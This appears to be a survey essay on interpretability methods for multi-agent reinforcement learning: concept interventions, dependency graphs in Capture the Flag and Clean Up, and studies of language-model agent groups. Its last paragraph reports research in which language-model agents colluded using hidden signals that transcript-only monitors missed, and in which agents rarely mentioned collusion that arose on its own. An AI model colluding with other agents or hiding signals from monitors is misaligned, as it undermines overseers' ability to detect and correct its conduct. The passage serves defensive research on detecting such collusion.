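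The opposite result is harder to interpret. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* contains a counterexample in Chapter 3, where three pursuers chase a faster evader. In one version, each pursuer sees only itself and the evader, but the pursuers still learn to coordinate through fixed roles, with each always approaching from its own angle. They caught the evader at some speeds where running straight at it failed, but failed when their speed fell to 0.8 of the evader's. Pursuers that could see one another succeeded at half the evader's speed.

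Overwriting teammate estimates would have no effect on the first group, because its agents have none. If reward doesn't fall, the researchers conclude only that the agents are not "explicitly coordinating", meaning that they are not directly using signals from each other. The test therefore detects whether agents respond to a teammate, and a team can cooperate well even if they don't.

Agents could also coordinate through shared objects. A waiter that fetches a dish whenever the pot is ready is responding to its partner's work, but it needs to know only whether the pot is ready. Overwriting its estimates of the partner would not change this behavior.

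Even so, the intervention avoids mistaking independent behavior for coordination, which can happen when agents are only observed. Chapter 3 also scores coordination by measuring how much one pursuer's actions influence the others' next actions. When three pursuers ran at a much faster evader and ignored one another, they happened to form a triangle around it for 60 steps, and their average coordination score rose slightly. The dissertation calls this "phantom coordination". Overwriting what those pursuers knew about their teammates would not have changed their behavior, correctly showing that they were acting independently.

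Reward is also an indirect measure, since a policy may use a concept in ways that rarely affect the score. *Prism* (2026), which adds a concept bottleneck to a single Go-playing agent, also measures how often overriding a concept changes the chosen move. A separate test replaces the agent's moves with random ones whenever a particular concept is active. Ranking concepts by how often they were active would have misjudged their effect on the win rate. The most common concept was active in 33.0% of positions, but randomizing moves in those positions lowered the win rate by only 9.4 percentage points. Doing the same for another concept, active in 15.4% of positions, lowered it by 48.2 points.

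### Correcting mistakes in a game of tag

Zabounidis, Campbell and colleagues (2023), in *Concept Learning for Interpretable Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, developed a similar design at about the same time, mainly so that people could correct agents' mistakes. Their agents defend a goal in a game of tag. "Hard" models act only on five kinds of concept, such as the attackers' positions and strategy. "Soft" models have three of these plus a residual, a channel for unnamed information. The defenders' win rates in simulation were:

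| | 2 against 2 | 3 against 3 | 5 against 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hard | 0.83 | 0.74 | 0.78 |
| Soft | 0.51 | 0.55 | 0.32 |
| No concepts | 0.19 | 0.16 | 0.31 |

Zabounidis and colleagues expect a larger residual to make a model more flexible but less interpretable. The hard models in the table have more concepts than the soft model, so the table doesn't rule out this trade-off even though the hard models are the most interpretable and also win most. A hard model limited to the soft model's three concepts won 23% of its two-against-two games, compared with 51% for the soft model. The residual therefore helps when the list of concepts is incomplete. The study did not measure interpretability, so the claim that a larger residual reduces it remains a conjecture.

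On real robots, the hard model's win rate rose from 0.25 to 0.95 when a program corrected all its concepts. Correcting only orientation and position gave 0.80, and correcting two more concepts lowered this to 0.60. This drop resembles the harm from partial corrections in the bird classifiers, but if each rate comes from 20 games, as in the main robot tests, it amounts to four wins and could be chance.

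Some of these interventions set a concept to a specific wrong value and checked whether the behavior matched. When the researchers changed the agents' estimates to indicate that the attackers would go left, the defenders moved left. When they changed the estimates to indicate that an opponent was within range, the agents tried to tag far more often. Such matching behavior is better evidence of how a policy uses a concept than a fall in reward, which almost any disruption might cause. The cooking study could have used a similar test, for instance by changing the waiter's estimate to indicate that its partner had turned toward the pot and checking whether the waiter fetched a dish.

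### Choosing the concepts, or doing without them

*Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* lists two limitations besides the need to specify concepts by hand. The combined loss can complicate training, and the agents are not guaranteed to converge to a particular kind of equilibrium, a set of strategies from which no agent gains by deviating alone. Ordinary multi-agent training with neural networks often lacks such guarantees too.

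Newer methods make the choice of concepts less dependent on guesswork. Raman, Milani and Fang (2026), in *Selecting Decision-Relevant Concepts in Reinforcement Learning*, choose from a bank of candidates for a single agent. They keep concepts that distinguish situations calling for different actions. Let ε be the largest difference in the value of any action between two states that the chosen concepts can't tell apart. The policy's loss in long-run value, compared with the best possible policy, is then at most

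2ε / (1 − γ)²

where γ, between 0 and 1, is the weight on future rewards. The guarantee is loose. At a typical γ of 0.99, it allows a loss of 20,000 times ε. In experiments, though, the method recovered sets that people had chosen by hand and matched or exceeded their performance. It also made corrections more effective. People or language models still have to supply the candidates.

Sun, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Escaping Local Views*, let teams of agents learn their own concepts without labels. To keep the concepts tied to what an agent sees, they train a decoder to reconstruct the agent's observation from its concepts. This removes the need for a list of concepts, but someone must still work out what each learned concept means, as with MOHBA.

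Poupart and colleagues object that built-in interpretability often compromises performance and fails to capture emergent behavior. The cooking agents are a partial counterexample, since they performed as well as ordinary PPO agents and came to rely on orientation, though nobody had designed them to. But they operated in small grid worlds where a short list could cover nearly everything relevant. Poupart and colleagues prefer methods that examine or alter the internal activity of trained networks. Such methods could in principle support a similar intervention on an ordinary agent, if researchers could find where its network represents the teammate. Poupart and colleagues acknowledge that these methods can produce illusory explanations and that causal effects are hard to disentangle.

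Researchers can also turn an explanation into a strategy and see whether it works. *MEASE* (Wai, Geng and colleagues, 2026) records the actions of trained teams and compresses them into a schedule of joint actions, each with a time interval and a number of repetitions. Teams that followed these schedules won 93.2% of their games, compared with 93.7% for the original policies. Participants in a 31-person study found the explanations clear and useful.

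The method keeps only actions that a minimum number of agents perform in the same interval. With a minimum of two, it could discard much of what the tomato picker and the waiter do, since they have different jobs. The high win rate also doesn't show that the original agents were responding to one another. Fixed roles may have been enough to win if agents following a timetable can win almost as often.

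## Identifying roles and dependencies in larger groups

Both agents in the kitchen have the same goal. *Responsible Emergent Multi-Agent Behavior* also applies concept interventions to two Melting Pot games in which the agents' interests conflict. In Capture the Flag, two teams compete, while in Clean Up, all agents benefit from work that earns the agent doing it almost no reward. The workshop abstract by Grupen and colleagues mentions neither game, so the results come from the dissertation chapter. *Concept MARL*, the code for the workshop paper, includes modified versions of both games.

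### Attackers and defenders

In Capture the Flag, two red agents and two blue agents start at opposite ends of an arena, and each team has a flag at its home base. A team scores by carrying the other team's flag home. Agents can zap an opponent to make it drop a flag, and they can paint the floor their team's color, which blocks opponents until they repaint it. Teammates share the reward for a capture. Each agent also earns individual rewards for picking up the opposing flag, returning a stolen one, or zapping a flag carrier. The rules don't assign roles, so any division of labor has to emerge in training.

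The researchers overwrote individual estimates at intervals during training and measured the red team's reward. Early on, the reward was zero with or without the interventions, so the test had no effect to detect. Around checkpoint 45, the red team's reward turned negative, apparently because the blue team had learned to capture the red team's flag. By checkpoint 55, the red team was scoring. The dissertation treats such a swing as a sign that at least one team has learned a new strategy, but the reward curve does not show what the red agents had learned.

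At checkpoint 55, the two red agents, R1 and R2, reacted differently to the interventions:

| Overwritten estimate | Red team's reward falls for R1? | Red team's reward falls for R2? |
|---|---|---|
| Its own orientation | Yes | Yes |
| Its teammate's orientation | No | Yes |
| The blue attacker's orientation | Yes | Yes |
| The other blue agent's orientation | No | Yes |
| Red flag's position | Yes | Yes |
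| Blue flag's position | No | Yes |

The researchers concluded that R1 was a defender because it seemed to track only its own flag and the opponent trying to steal it. They interpreted R2 as an attacker, which has to get past both blue agents, pick up their flag and bring it home.

To check this, they looked at a recorded trajectory from the same point in training. R2 went to the blue base, took the flag and returned with it, passing both blue agents on the way. R1 stayed at the red base and defended it against a blue attacker. The recording fits the prediction, but it is a single example, and the researchers already knew what they expected to see. A stronger check would have people who had not seen the intervention results label the roles in many recordings from several checkpoints.

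Someone could have identified the roles without any interventions, by watching the recording or simply counting the time each agent spends near each base. The interventions add evidence about what information the agents use. They suggest that R1's defense depends on which way the blue attacker is facing, which would be hard to tell from a recording.

R2's results are harder to interpret because every intervention lowered the team's reward. An attacker may well need all six estimates, but the same pattern would appear if any unusual input disrupted R2's policy. The researchers tested for this in the kitchen by using familiar replacement values, but they don't describe a similar test for Capture the Flag. R2 was also the agent bringing home the flags, so almost any disruption to it would lower the team's reward. In that case, the pattern would still suggest that R2 was an attacker, but it would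 be little evidence of which agents R2 was tracking.

### Linking interventions with similar outcomes

The results of six interventions on each of two agents fit in a small table. A larger group involves many more interventions, and their effects can spread from one agent to another. The researchers therefore developed a method that turns all the results into a graph.

Kim and her coauthors overwrite one concept in one agent and record the average reward of every agent in the group. These rewards form one row of a matrix X. They repeat this for every concept in every agent, so each row corresponds to a different intervention. The columns can also hold other outcomes, such as how many steps each agent spends standing still.

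They then try to reconstruct each row from the others using Lasso, a form of linear regression that favors solutions with few non-zero weights. For the row X_k, it finds the weights β that minimize

‖X_k − Σ_{l≠k} β_kl X_l‖² + α Σ_{l≠k} |β_kl|

The first term is the error in reconstructing the row. The second penalizes large weights and drives many of them to exactly zero, and α sets the penalty's strength. The graph has an edge between interventions k and l if either β_kl or β_lk is nonzero.

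The dissertation illustrates the method with a game of levers and doors. Two agents enter a room with two levers, and the color of the wall indicates which lever is correct. Agent 1 pulls a lever, then Agent 2 does, and each receives a reward of 1 for choosing correctly. If both are right, Agent 1 goes on alone to a room with K doors, where the door marked with a gold star gives another reward of 1. Agent 1 has a concept for the lever and a concept for the door, while Agent 2 has only a lever concept. Overwriting a concept makes the corresponding choice random.

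Suppose there are two doors. If the experimenter overwrites Agent 1's door concept, Agent 1 still earns 1 from the lever and has an even chance of finding the right door:

1 + 1/2 = 1.5

If the experimenter overwrites Agent 2's lever concept instead, Agent 1 again earns 1 from its own lever. It now reaches the second room only half the time, but always picks the right door when it does, so it again expects 1.5. The full set of expected rewards, assuming that Agent 2 takes its turn even when Agent 1 is wrong, is:

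| Overwritten concept | Agent 1's reward | Agent 2's reward |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Agent 1's lever | 1 | 1 |
| Agent 1's door | 1.5 | 1 |
| Agent 2's lever | 1.5 | 0.5 |

The resulting graph has a strong edge between Agent 1's door concept and Agent 2's lever concept. The dissertation interprets this to mean that Agent 1's choice of door relies heavily on Agent 2's choice of lever. This is true in one sense, because Agent 1 never reaches the doors unless Agent 2 chooses the correct lever. But once Agent 1 is in the room, only the gold star affects which door it picks.

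With four doors, overwriting the door concept leaves Agent 1 with 1 + 1/4 = 1.25, while overwriting Agent 2's lever concept still leaves Agent 1 with 1.5. Agent 1 depends on Agent 2 as much as before, but the payoffs no longer match. They matched earlier only because a random choice between two doors has the same odds as one between two levers. The regression does not require an exact match, so the edge might remain, depending on α and on whether the researcher first subtracts each row's average. In either case, an edge indicates similar outcomes, which do not by themselves prove dependence.

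The graph also misses a dependence in the example. Agent 1 can't reach the doors without pulling the right lever itself, but the graph has no edge between the agent's lever and door concepts. A graph could also show a dependence that doesn't exist. Suppose two cooks work separately but share their reward equally. Overwriting either cook's estimate of its own position might reduce the team's reward by the same amount, which would produce two nearly identical rows and probably an edge, although neither cook depends on the other.

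### Who depends on whom in Clean Up

The agents in Clean Up harvest apples beside a river. Pollution builds up in the river, slowing and eventually stopping the growth of new apples, so at least one agent has to clean the river. An agent earns a reward of 1 for eating an apple. The researchers added a reward of 0.01 for cleaning because agents took much longer to learn to clean without it.

At first, the interventions seemed to show that Agents 1 and 2 were working together. Their rewards rose and fell together across the interventions. Both also spent more time standing still, and the distance between them shrank. According to the dissertation, it is reasonable to conclude from these figures that the two coordinate their movements and need accurate estimates of each other.

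The graph suggested a different explanation. It had no edges between Agent 1's estimates about Agent 2 and Agent 2's estimates about Agent 1, but it had a strong edge between Agent 1's estimates of the nearest pollution's position and of Agent 4's orientation.

According to the researchers, Agent 4 runs back and forth to clean the river, and apples then appear in the area it has left. Agent 1 uses its estimates of Agent 4's orientation and the pollution to decide when to run there and eat them. When the researchers overwrite either estimate, Agent 1's behavior breaks down and it collides with Agent 2, so both lose reward. The researchers point to a recorded trajectory that shows the collision, and they conclude that Agent 1 exploits Agent 4's public service.

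This account is plausible and would be hard to reach from rewards alone, but the graph supports only part of it. Both ends of the edge are estimates inside Agent 1, so the edge means that corrupting either one affects the group in a similar way. The idea that Agent 1 is following Agent 4's cleaning comes from knowing the rules and watching the agents. The names of the estimates are probably trustworthy, since these are the agents that lost only a little reward in the leakage check.

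Two further experiments could test the account. The researchers could change Agent 1's estimate to indicate that Agent 4 had turned toward the river, and see whether Agent 1 ran for the apples. They could also remove Agent 2 and repeat the original interventions. If Agent 1 still lost its reward, the collision would be a side effect, as the researchers believe.

The missing edges between Agents 1 and 2 are weaker evidence. When several rows are nearly the same, Lasso tends to keep one and give the others a weight of zero, so two interventions can have similar outcomes without an edge between them. Overwriting Agent 1's estimates about Agent 2 and measuring how much reward Agent 1 loses is a simpler test of whether it relies on them.

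### How much data is behind each edge

Each regression has only as many data points as there are outcomes in a row. For the reward graph, that is one per agent. *Clean Up*, the documentation for another version of the game, lists seven players for Melting Pot's standard version, though the researchers' modified version may have had a different number. If there were seven, and each agent estimated the position and orientation of all seven as well as the nearest pollution and the nearest apple, there would be 16 concepts per agent and 112 interventions in total. Each regression would then fit seven numbers using 111 other rows.

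With so few numbers, many combinations of rows can fit equally well, and the choice of α strongly affects which edges appear. The lever-and-door game is an extreme case because each row has only two numbers. Once each row's average is subtracted, any two non-constant rows are perfectly correlated.

The researchers could test whether the edges are stable by repeating the analysis with different episodes and values of α and counting how often each edge appears. Appendix A.2.11 of the dissertation explains the regression but includes no such test.

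The researchers built two more graphs, one from the distances between agents and one from each agent's idle time, and the edge between pollution and Agent 4's orientation appeared in both. This is somewhat reassuring, particularly since seven agents would give 21 distances. However, all three graphs describe the same interventions on the same agents. A collision could leave two agents standing still, close together and earning nothing, which would affect all three measures.

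The Clean Up analysis covers one set of agents and does not report how many other trained groups developed the same pattern. In the kitchen, policies trained with identical settings learned quite different strategies, so another Clean Up group might have a different free rider or none. The dissertation says the method reveals dynamics that "could take humans many hours to detect", but it doesn't compare the method with people watching recordings.

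### Groups of language-model agents

Both games supply true values for every concept, but agents built on language models usually work in settings that don't. One option is to look for coordination in behavior alone. Riedl (2025), in *Emergent Coordination in Multi-Agent Language Models*, had groups of ten agents guess numbers that had to add up to a hidden target. The agents could not communicate and learned only whether their total was too high or too low. Riedl compared the games with shuffled versions of the same data, which broke either the agents' identities or the timing between them. A similar comparison would be useful for the Clean Up graph. Groups with plain instructions showed little coordinated alignment. Giving the agents personas made them consistently different from one another, but their contributions complemented each other toward the goal only when Riedl also told them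 to think about what the others might do. Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, studied a language model learning to play Diplomacy, a board game of negotiation and betrayal. They ran the transcripts through a separate model and used its internal features to describe how the play changed. They then tested whether the descriptions helped AI judges tell which of two excerpts came from later in training. Descriptions based on groups of related features significantly improved the judges' accuracy in 90% of cases, compared with 45% for single features. But in user studies, many descriptions that seemed helpful did not help people or even hindered them.

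Rose, Cullen and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability*, examined agents' internal activity. They trained probes on committee discussions in which some agents had instructions to collude, and combined the probes' scores across each group. For all four models tested, the best method then detected collusion almost perfectly in a blackjack game where the agents used hidden signals. Monitors that read only the transcripts failed in that game unless they had first seen examples of such signals. The probes worked less well in settings where agents had begun to collude without instructions. In one of these, the agents mentioned their coordination in only 2 of 229 collusive episodes, so reading the transcripts would rarely have revealed it. The method uses examples of instructed collusion instead of a simulator's labels, and Rose and colleagues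 caution that these examples may not fully capture the signals of collusion that agents develop on their own.
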